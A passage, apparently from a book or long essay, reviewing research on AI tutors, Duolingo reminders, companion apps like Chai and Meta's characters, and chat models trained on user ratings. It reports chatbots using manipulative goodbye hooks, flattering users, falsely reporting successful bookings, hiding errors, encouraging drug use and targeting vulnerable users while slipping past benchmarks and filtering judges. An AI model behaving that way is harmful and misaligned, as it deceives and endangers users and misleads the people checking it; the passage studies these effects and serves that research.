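Students' opinions can also change over time. In another physics course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why hard work can feel like failure, and by the end of the semester over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved. *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think* (Reuell, 2019) quotes Deslauriers as saying that overall evaluations rose in every Harvard course his team had converted. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because other things change over a semester. Still, it suggests that developers who want to use ratings should collect them at the end of a course. The imaginary tutor from the start asked for ratings after every exercise, when students had felt the effort but not yet the benefit.

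### Desirable difficulties

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that make people perform worse during practice but better later. Common examples are spreading practice over several days, mixing different types of problem, and trying to recall an answer instead of rereading it.

A student who solves ten problems of one type in a row can reuse the same method each time. If the types are mixed, the student has to work out which method each problem needs, as in an exam. Mixing leads to more mistakes while working, but it gives practice in choosing a method, which the student can skip when the problems are all of one type. Rereading, by contrast, makes a page familiar, and people easily mistake familiarity for the ability to recall what the page says.

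A difficulty helps only if the student can overcome it. Someone who doesn't understand fractions gains little from a mixed set of equations that all contain them, so developers can't simply reward a tutor for making work harder. But rewarding a tutor for the student's next correct answer, or for a good rating the same day, can train it to avoid even the useful difficulties.

Completion is also a weak measure of learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested a rule that made students practise until they got three answers right in a row. More students reached three in a row, but the rule alone did not improve their results on a delayed test. Those results looked better when students also got AI help after mistakes, though the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised. A tutor trained to produce runs of three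 would therefore have been rewarded for using the rule alone.

### The Maryland trial

In fall 2025, the University of Maryland tested an AI assistant it was considering for all 40,000 of its students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report the results for 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would get the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and answered questions using course materials the instructor had selected.

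In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with access to the assistant. Students opened fewer course pages (down 0.37), were active on fewer days (down 0.51) and participated less in online activities such as quizzes, assignments and discussions (down 0.90). Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29, with weaker evidence (P < 0.10). The estimated drop was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

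These are very large effects for a tool that few students opened. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and engineering courses. If the assistant harmed only its users, and use was about as common in the matched sections, each user would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37. That would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. The drop in participation would have required a loss of six standard deviations per user.

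So if the effect is real, access must have affected students who never opened the assistant. Liu and colleagues say readers should consider the wider AI environment. For instance, an official assistant might have encouraged students to use other chatbots, which its logs would not record. The apparent effect could also come from chance differences between instructors. The trial had thousands of students but randomised only 30 instructors, who differ in how strictly they grade and how many online activities they set.

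The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% for practice or test preparation, and under 1% for feedback on a student's own work.

In the survey, students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. This modest finding may be the most useful one for a developer choosing a reward, because a question that a student would otherwise have asked the instructor counts as engagement in the assistant's log. A company that looked only at that log could see use rise while participation in the rest of the course fell.

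Liu also worked on a study of younger students that came out in the same month. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona got access to Goblins, a mathematics tutor that can talk and draw on a shared whiteboard. Their teachers assigned the problems. Pupils who solved at least two a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study didn't randomise how many problems pupils solved, so the keener ones may simply have done more. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the college study randomised access to a tool that hardly anyone used, while this one compared heavier with lighter users.

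### Better practice, worse exams

In 2025 Bastani and colleagues published a field experiment in which students did use the tutor. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a later simulation of their trial, describes the setting as nearly 1,000 students in 50 classrooms at a large high school in Turkey, with classrooms assigned at random. Some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Others had a version with instructions to guide them without giving the solution, and the rest had no AI. All of them later took an exam without help. The website Live in the Future gives these results relative to students who had no AI:

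| Version | Practice with the chatbot | Later exam without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that guides | 127% better | About the same |

A developer who saw only the practice scores would have judged both chatbots a great success. The first one evidently did some of the students' thinking for them. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* concludes that the restrictions in the second version largely avoided this harm. But a tutor should do more than avoid harm, and students who used the second version improved by 127% in practice yet were no better prepared for the exam than students who used their textbooks.

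Restricting an AI tutor doesn't always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a text to study for an exam with prizes for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first. With money at stake, the university students may have used the tutor to understand the text, while the school students used theirs to finish the exercises.

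In a longer trial, *One Click Away*, 18 middle schools in Tennessee used Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the free learning site Khan Academy, for two years. Khanmigo was set to coach rather than give answers. Assignment to Khanmigo raised math scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy practice without the AI.

### Duolingo's reminders

None of the tutors in these trials was trained to increase how much people use it. The language-learning app Duolingo has software that is trained to do this, but that software controls only the daily reminder to practise. Yancey and Settles published the method in 2020, and Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* (2020) explains it for a general audience.

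Staff write the reminder templates in advance, and a bandit algorithm chooses which one to send to each learner. The algorithm receives a reward when the learner completes a lesson. Duolingo's released records cover 200 million reminders and show whether the user responded within two hours.

Choosing which reminder to send is harder than an ordinary bandit problem, partly because some reminders suit only some learners. Suppose 60% of people with long streaks practise after any reminder, compared with 20% of everyone else. A reminder about keeping a long streak would then score 60% even if it had no effect. Duolingo therefore compares each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

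The second is that people respond less to a reminder they have just seen, whereas an ordinary bandit algorithm finds the best option and repeats it. Duolingo lowers the score of a recently used reminder and lets it recover along a forgetting curve, the kind it also uses to model how people forget words. With invented numbers, a reminder that normally scores 5 might lose 2 points when a learner receives it, with the loss halving every 15 days. It would score 3 at first, 4 after 15 days and 4.5 after 30, and Duolingo would send other reminders in the meantime.

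*Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, a newsletter by vicki, reports a live test of Duolingo's bandit algorithm for choosing reminders. The algorithm raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the share of new users who came back by over 2%. The baseline chose at random among suitable reminders, which years of A/B tests had already improved. In the newsletter, vicki argues that Duolingo's interests and the learner's coincide here, because people who don't practise a language forget it.

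That argument is fair for reminders. The bandit can't make lessons easier, so it can't raise its reward by teaching people to expect less of a lesson. It could learn to send messages that make people feel guilty, since its reward is the same whether someone practises out of guilt or enthusiasm. It also gets full reward when someone completes a lesson that taught them nothing new. If Duolingo used the same reward to choose the lessons, the software would have many more ways to raise it without teaching.

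### Do streaks improve proficiency?

Duolingo has also tested its streak features, and *Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the results. Highlighting streaks raised daily users by 1% and 14-day retention by 3%. Inviting users at the end of a lesson to bet on keeping their streak raised seven-day retention by 14%. These figures measure use, not how much of a language anyone learned. Khan Academy removed its streak feature because people who lost a streak through no fault of their own could become discouraged.

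Aulagnon and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on streaks in education that also measures learning. It covered 60,000 pupils in Peru who had used a mathematics app the year before. The app offered 30 exercises a week over six weeks of the summer holiday. Each week, one group got a message announcing the exercises and another about the pupil's streak. A second group got the announcement and a personal reminder or congratulation, a third got only the announcement, and a control group got nothing.

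Only 5.3% of the control group opened the app. Streak messages raised the share who opened it by 2.8 percentage points and personal reminders by 3.8. But among pupils who opened it at least once, those sent streak messages came back in more weeks than those sent personal reminders, so the two kinds of message had similar effects on total use.

On a test the following week, pupils who got streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group. Only about 1,500 pupils, 2.5% of the total, took the test. Those who got streak messages were more likely to take it, so the two groups of test-takers may have differed in other ways. Their scores also weren't significantly higher than those of pupils who got other messages. The result is encouraging evidence that getting children to practise more helps them learn, but much weaker evidence that streaks work better than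 an ordinary reminder.

### A tutor that nobody uses

Engagement still matters, because students learn nothing from a tutor they don't use. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which elementary schools set aside time for an AI reading tutor. Nearly half of the pupils left to use it on their own never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Barshay describes a "five-percent problem" across educational technology, where only about one student in twenty uses a product as much as its makers recommend. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) notes that well-designed older tutoring systems taught significantly more in rigorous studies, but many students didn't want to use them.

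Use is necessary for learning, but more use doesn't always bring more learning. In *Access is Not Enough*, use stayed low even after human helpers raised it by one to four minutes a week. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that in the wider research, human oversight improves engagement but not achievement.

Whether extra use improves learning seems to depend on how the software produces it. In Peru, every group had the same exercises, so a pupil who came back more often did more mathematics. When designers change the teaching itself, the link between use and learning is much less reliable, as the easy versions of the number-line game showed. Adak and colleagues describe a conversational tutor that engaged students more than reading did but gave no significant short-term advantage in learning. Engagement and learning can still rise together, at least when designers set out to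 teach. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), a randomised trial with college students, found that they learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active class and also felt more engaged.

A tutor trained on use or ratings would not be trained to produce learning. Even a strong correlation between use and learning among today's tutors would be limited reassurance about such a tutor, because the designers of today's tutors mostly didn't choose their methods by searching for whatever kept students longest.

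None of these experiments tests what happens in the imaginary class, where pupils come to want less from a lesson and the tutor learns from their new ratings. The Harvard students had only two classes, so their tastes had little time to change. The tutors in Maryland, Turkey and Tennessee weren't learning from ratings, and Duolingo's bandit learned only which message to send. A direct test would need to compare a tutor that retrains on its students' ratings for several terms with one that doesn't. Both groups of students would take the same exams without help, and the researchers would also need to ask them before and after how hard a problem they would choose.

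## Companion apps trained for longer conversations and return visits

Duolingo used data about app use to train its reminders, but not its lessons. In a companion app, the conversation is the whole product, so training the software to keep people talking can affect everything the user gets.

Chai is an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. Its founder, William Beauchamp, said in a January 2025 interview with the technology podcast Latent Space that hardly anyone used the first bots, which offered things like news and recipes. Then his sister added a therapist bot. The next day the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it. The company then turned to characters people could talk to. At that stage, a person looked at usage figures and decided what to build next. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rewarding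 Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how Chai later automated part of that choice.

### How Chai picks a reply

The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had trained it further on novels because ordinary conversations made it bland. Irvine and colleagues did not change this model but built a second one to choose among its replies.

They first labelled millions of old replies automatically. In the simplest scheme, the last reply before a user stopped writing gets a 0 and every earlier reply gets a 1. A stricter version gives a 1 only if the user then sent at least two more messages. Another scheme gives a 0 to any reply the user rejected by pressing the button for a different one.

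A reward model then learns to predict the label. For the reply *r*_i, it estimates

*R*(*r*_i) = P(*y*_i = 1 | *r*_i, the conversation so far),

where *y*_i is the label. The reward model was a small version of GPT-2, an older language model, and in most tests it read only the last 256 tokens (word fragments) of the conversation. At each turn, the chatbot writes four replies, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling.

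Users' ordinary behavior supplies these labels at almost no cost. In an undated blog post, Chai Research reported serving over 70 million replies a day. It said users asked for a different reply about 14 million times a day and ended about 6 million conversations, but rated only about 700,000 replies.

### Longer conversations and more return visits

Chai measured conversation length by randomly assigning new and existing users to the chatbot with or without a reward model, usually following them for 12 hours. Training the reward model on ten times as much data increased the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a maximum gain of 70%, but the largest gain among the individual test results is about 54%, which partly reflects a switch to a better chatbot. The reward model alone produced gains of up to about 51%.

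Retention took longer to test. Chai assigned new users, in groups of at least 10,000, to one version for thirty days and counted how many were still active at the end. One test compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
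| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best reward model would have raised that to 13.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected brought back twice as many extra users, though it barely lengthened conversations. A company that wants users to return therefore has some reason not to prolong their conversations. Conversation length is also a crude measure. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, although the replies were no worse.

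### What the reward model can't tell apart

The reward model can learn which replies people tend to answer, but not why. A reply is labeled 1 whether the user writes back because the story is exciting, because the reply annoyed them, or because it feels rude to leave a question unanswered. If a user logs off happily after an hour, the last reply is labeled 0, just as it would be if they had given up out of boredom.

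This matters most when someone tries to leave. Suppose a user writes that they should go to sleep. One candidate reply wishes them good night, and another mentions a secret the character has never told anyone. Conversations usually end after the first kind of reply and often continue after the second. A reward model that has learned this pattern will score the second reply higher, even though it predicts only a message or two ahead.

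Best-of-N sampling can then make a rare response common without changing the chatbot itself. If the chatbot responds to one goodbye in ten with a hook like this, and the reward model always scores hooks highest, the chance that at least one of four candidates is a hook is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With 16 candidates, it is 81%.

The button for rejecting replies gives some protection, because a user who dislikes the hook can ask for something else. It doesn't help if the user answers the hook anyway to be polite.

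Chai also compared its reward models by their thirty-day results, a real example of the outer round of selection that Krueger and colleagues simulated. A version could win because people enjoyed it more or because they had come to rely on it.

### What companies have said since

Beauchamp told Latent Space that by January 2025 Chai was generating 16 candidates for each reply. A typical session lasted 90 minutes, and the user might send 150 messages. Beauchamp said a reward model could start by predicting whether the user will respond. Chai had also begun to host models from outside developers and rank them by asking users which of two replies they preferred. Beauchamp was aware that such preferences can be shallow, and said that training any model to swear would make it 20% funnier to users. In a June 2025 press release, carried by the news site WFMJ, Chai still presented better 30-day retention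 as a benefit of its training methods.

A second detailed account, Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, which Meta measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them if they used them at all. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions against the current one for a week each. Seven did better, with gains of up to 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in amount of use.

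Meta got its main reward from paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, but used these only to help select training examples. They concluded that such signals were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. For instance, people often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model could earn approval with flattery. (Chai's label for continued conversation has the opposite bias, because it counts a friendly good night as a failure.)

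Over-training in version 12 led people who used Meta's characters to use them 2.9% less, even though the company's reward model for user conversations rated that version better than its predecessor 70.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a score above 65% as a warning. That rule helps protect Meta's engagement figures when the reward model is inaccurate, but it wouldn't protect users if the model accurately predicted engagement and rewarded unhealthy ways of keeping them talking. The published measures include engagement, obedience to a character's description, tone and wrongful refusals, but not loneliness or dependence.

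In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta also reports that people who gave its general assistant more thumbs up on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and that "Love" reactions were an even stronger sign of retention. Less information is available about other companion apps, and Nie and colleagues describe the methods behind Character.AI and Replika as opaque.

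### How companions respond to a goodbye

Researchers without access to a company's training can still examine what its chatbot does when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations, so the most involved users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

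They then tested six companion apps, saying goodbye to each one 200 times. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a prepared line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read each response and looked for six tactics, including complaints that the user was leaving too soon, claims that the companion would suffer, hooks that promised something interesting, and language about physically holding the user back.

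PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of its responses, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used none. Complaints that the user was leaving too soon were the most common tactic, appearing in about a third of the manipulative responses.

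To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The software then prompted them to send a goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment on the risks to a company, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with one of these tactics or a neutral reply. They imagined that the exchange came from an app they used and rated, on scales up to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

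| Response to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app | Intention to criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
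| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The study's headline figure, up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye, refers to the number of messages people sent after the hook. The hooks added only three or four messages and less than a minute and a half. The software had told these participants to say goodbye, so they may have been less keen to leave than someone who needs to sleep.

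Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt when Jessie answered. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry replies were short. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The researchers didn't assign these feelings at random, so the evidence about them is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work.

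De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after the chatbot used a tactic to keep them from leaving. About three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. Some participants reassured Jessie or offered to come back later, even after it had pretended to grab them. Chai's simplest label would have counted each of these answers as a success for the chatbot's reply before it.

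In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who received a neutral farewell.

The grabbed arm and the claim to exist only for the user looked most harmful to the company. Both also made people more likely to say that the company deserved to be sued. The hook kept people longest and did the company no significant harm on any measure, although participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Participants reported only their intentions towards an imaginary app. But if real customers react similarly, a company that watches for complaints and cancellations will remove the clingy replies and keep the hook. Chai's stricter label could have a similar effect, since it requires two more messages from the user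 and only the hook drew more than two on average.

### Where the tactics came from

The results don't establish that these apps try to keep people from leaving because their makers trained them on engagement, and Chai fits that explanation poorly. Its maker has the most explicit published record of such training, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics.

A designer could have told the chatbot to keep users talking. The model could also have picked up the habit from ordinary text, since characters in fiction often beg someone not to leave, and Chai trained its chatbot on novels. Users may also have written it into the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and the creator of a jealous boyfriend who blocks the door may have wanted him to act that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave the origin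 of the tactics open. They take the absence of these tactics in Flourish as evidence that an app's purpose influences how it behaves, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) provide a better test of the causal link in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public Meta chatbot, to its users. Like Chai, they trained a model to predict whether the user would reply, generated several candidate replies (20 in this case) and picked the one with the highest score. They also tried other signals, including whether the user's next message was joyful and at least five words long.

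| How the reply was chosen | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | 17% | 9% | 11.5% |
| User likely to reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16% |
| User likely to reply with joy | 8.5% | 6% | 12% |

Choosing replies that people were likely to answer made the BlenderBot chatbot more provocative. Pang and colleagues suggest that this method may have favoured messages that provoked people into answering once more. Human judges did not find these replies better than BlenderBot's ordinary ones, but they did prefer replies chosen for joy.

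The chatbot and the pool of old conversations were the same in each case, so the choice of signal must have made the difference. Selecting for replies can therefore produce unpleasant behaviour that no designer requested. The study doesn't establish that the companion apps acquired their farewells this way, because Pang and colleagues used a small model, did not examine goodbyes, and never tested the new versions on users to see whether people stayed longer.

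Chai could settle the question for its own app by comparing how the same characters say goodbye with and without the reward model. Outsiders could start with the models and data that Irvine and colleagues released. If the reward model consistently scored "Before you go" above "Good night", that would be direct evidence that Chai's engagement data had trained it to favour hooks.

### Loneliness and dependence

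Users of companion apps often say the apps help them. Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai users with eating disorders or depression had credited the app with helping them, though as its founder he is not a neutral source. There is also independent evidence of short-term benefit. De Freitas and colleagues report finding in earlier research that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. That research included a study in which 314 people talked to a companion every day for a week.

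Each conversation in that study lasted 15 minutes, and the companion ran on GPT-4. The benefit may not carry over to an app tuned for retention, with sessions of an hour and a half. A week is also too short to show much about dependence. De Freitas and colleagues mention that users described something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, which is one sign that dependence can develop.

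For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 adults in the United States over six months. All of them used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight also kept a diary for four weeks. They used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not companion apps. Most had started with work or study tasks and drifted into talking about their private lives, often without noticing.

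Participants valued having someone to talk to at any hour without being judged, and said the chatbots helped them put feelings into words. One said it "felt a lot less lonely". They also described becoming dependent, and said the chatbots confirmed only their side of a dispute. Many knew about these problems and kept using the chatbots. Vecchione and colleagues recruited only regular users and had no comparison group, so their study can't show how common dependence is or whether the chatbots caused it. They also cite research from 2026 that links long exposure to flattering chatbots with less satisfaction in human company and a weaker preference for advice from close friends and family.

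None of this research compared a companion trained for retention with an otherwise identical one, so the effect of that training on loneliness or dependence is still unmeasured. The interviews give one reason to interpret retention figures carefully. Several participants had lost access to therapy or could no longer afford it, and one who used a chatbot to talk through difficult feelings said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." If someone in that position visits daily for a month, it could mean that the chatbot is helping, that the person has become dependent on it, or that they have nobody else to talk to.

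## Chat models trained on user ratings

Chai trained its reward model to predict whether people would write back. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should give better information because users are directly judging the reply. Someone who answers a clingy message out of politeness can still press thumbs down. Like Chai's labels, these ratings take almost no effort to collect.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from user ratings when some users reward bad advice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth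 as thumbs down, so 160 conversations gave ten of each.

The researchers then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Many similar methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message, but KTO needs only individual replies marked good or bad, which a thumbs button provides. The updated chatbot then had new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

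### What the chatbot learned

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as going back to a drug | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket or table, when the booking system has failed | Good news (mentioning the error usually earned a low rating) | To report a success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
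| Advice on a risky act | The user's going ahead, because the act always turned out to be enjoyable | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot gave almost no harmful replies, apart from some poor advice on risky acts and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In the most dangerous therapy subjects, the share of harmful replies eventually reached 100%. One simulated user, a chef who has survived an overdose, asks about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot calls it "a great idea". When another user, who has had an organ transplant, is unsure about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents rejection, the chatbot recommends taking a short break from it.

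The same thing happened with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and early tests with a different training method gave similar results. None of this required long-term planning, since each conversation lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly.

### Flattery or steering

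Flattery exploits a preference the user already has, while steering changes the user. A chef who already wants heroin, for example, gives the chatbot a good rating for approving. The chatbot therefore learned flattery in the therapy and politics settings, though the word sounds too mild for some of its replies. A false report of a successful booking is neither flattery nor steering. It works because the user can't see the error message, and only until they arrive at the restaurant.

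The advice setting simulates steering. The chatbot sways an undecided user's decision, and the user then gives a higher rating while enjoying the result. This resembles the invented tutor's first easy session, which changes the student and raises later ratings. But in the advice setting, the researchers had decided in advance that the risky act would be enjoyable, and the change was a single decision in a short conversation. Williams and colleagues call all four results "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values.

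### Two gameable users in a hundred

A gameable user is someone who can be led to give good feedback by harmful means. In the first experiments, every user was gameable. This is implausible for therapy, since many people would rather hear a hard truth than have a therapist approve of their drinking, so the researchers added users who rewarded good advice. Each user came with notes like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

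Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else appropriately. One example uses two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. When the notes describe him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the chatbot praises his courage and offers to help. When they describe him as believing that the chatbot is infallible, it tells him that his staff are weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

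The word "gullible" might have made gameable users too easy to target, so the researchers tried other cues, making half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned to target the red group even faster. Perhaps its safety training had made it more careful with people described as gullible. In another version, the first messages were identical, and the chatbot had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. With weaker cues, the chatbot targeted users less accurately, so it spared some gameable users but harmed people who had never rewarded bad advice.

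In a post about the work, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. For example, a language model can learn about Paris even though only a tiny part of its training text mentions the city. According to OpenAI's spring 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2% of that is 10 million.

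This kind of harm is hard to see in an average. If a chatbot gave a harmful reply to every gameable user and to nobody else, the overall rate would be 2%, and an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding no harm. Standard benchmarks are even less likely to reveal it, because their questions don't include notes about a vulnerable user. In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report scores on two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one test of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

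| Version of the chatbot | Changes its answers to suit the user | Changes its feedback to suit the user | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety examples added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The version that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on the benchmarks as the original model. A company could rerun them with each user's notes attached, which the researchers expect would catch some of the harm but probably not all of it.

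### Two remedies that partly failed

The first remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training, and the last row of the table shows the result. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful replies became only slightly less common in some settings and hardly changed in others. Benchmark scores still improved, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was solved.

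The second remedy was to filter the training data. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each conversation, and the researchers left out the harmful ones. They tried several versions, including one that gave the judge a list of principles and one that used harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from reporting false successes, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. In one conversation, a user wants a weekend pass to a film festival and wonders whether reading subtitles will be tiring. The chatbot agrees that it can be, suggests trying a shorter film first and never mentions that the booking system has failed. The judge had access to the error message, and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception, but it still let many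 of these conversations through. Users are less likely to discover this mild steering than a false report of a successful booking.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. The researchers suspect that it extrapolated from the conversations that remained. Suppose the judge scores harm from 0 to 10 and removes everything above 3. If users rate replies that score 3 higher than replies that score 1, training moves the chatbot towards more harm, and nothing in the data discourages it from going past 3. To prevent this, developers would have to make sure that users don't consistently prefer the slightly more harmful of two acceptable replies, which is much harder than removing the most harmful ones.

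The researchers also asked trained chatbots to write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning occasionally included a plan to exploit the user, but usually the chatbot argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case the chatbot wrote that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, then concluded that the doctors were wrong. An auditor who searched the reasoning for bad intentions would have missed most of the harmful responses.

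### How far simulated users can be trusted

The earlier objection to simulated users applies here too, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made gameable users reward harmful replies. They also made every booking fail and every risky act turn out well.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They add that the targeting result needs only a few people to give ratings of this kind. Some people like to have their views confirmed, most rate a reply before they know how the advice turned out, and users can't see everything the software does. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, who found similar but milder effects with human evaluators.

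This is a good answer to doubts that gameable users exist, but it is less convincing on whether their ratings would be consistent enough to learn from. The simulated users rated every conversation, and the gameable users consistently rewarded the model for supporting what they already wanted to do. Real users rate much less often (Chai's users rated about one reply in a hundred) and for many different reasons. Commercial developers also combine ratings with other rewards, which may limit the effects of bad ratings.

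Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. They suggest the training could have contributed, but a handful of cases isn't enough to establish that it did.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

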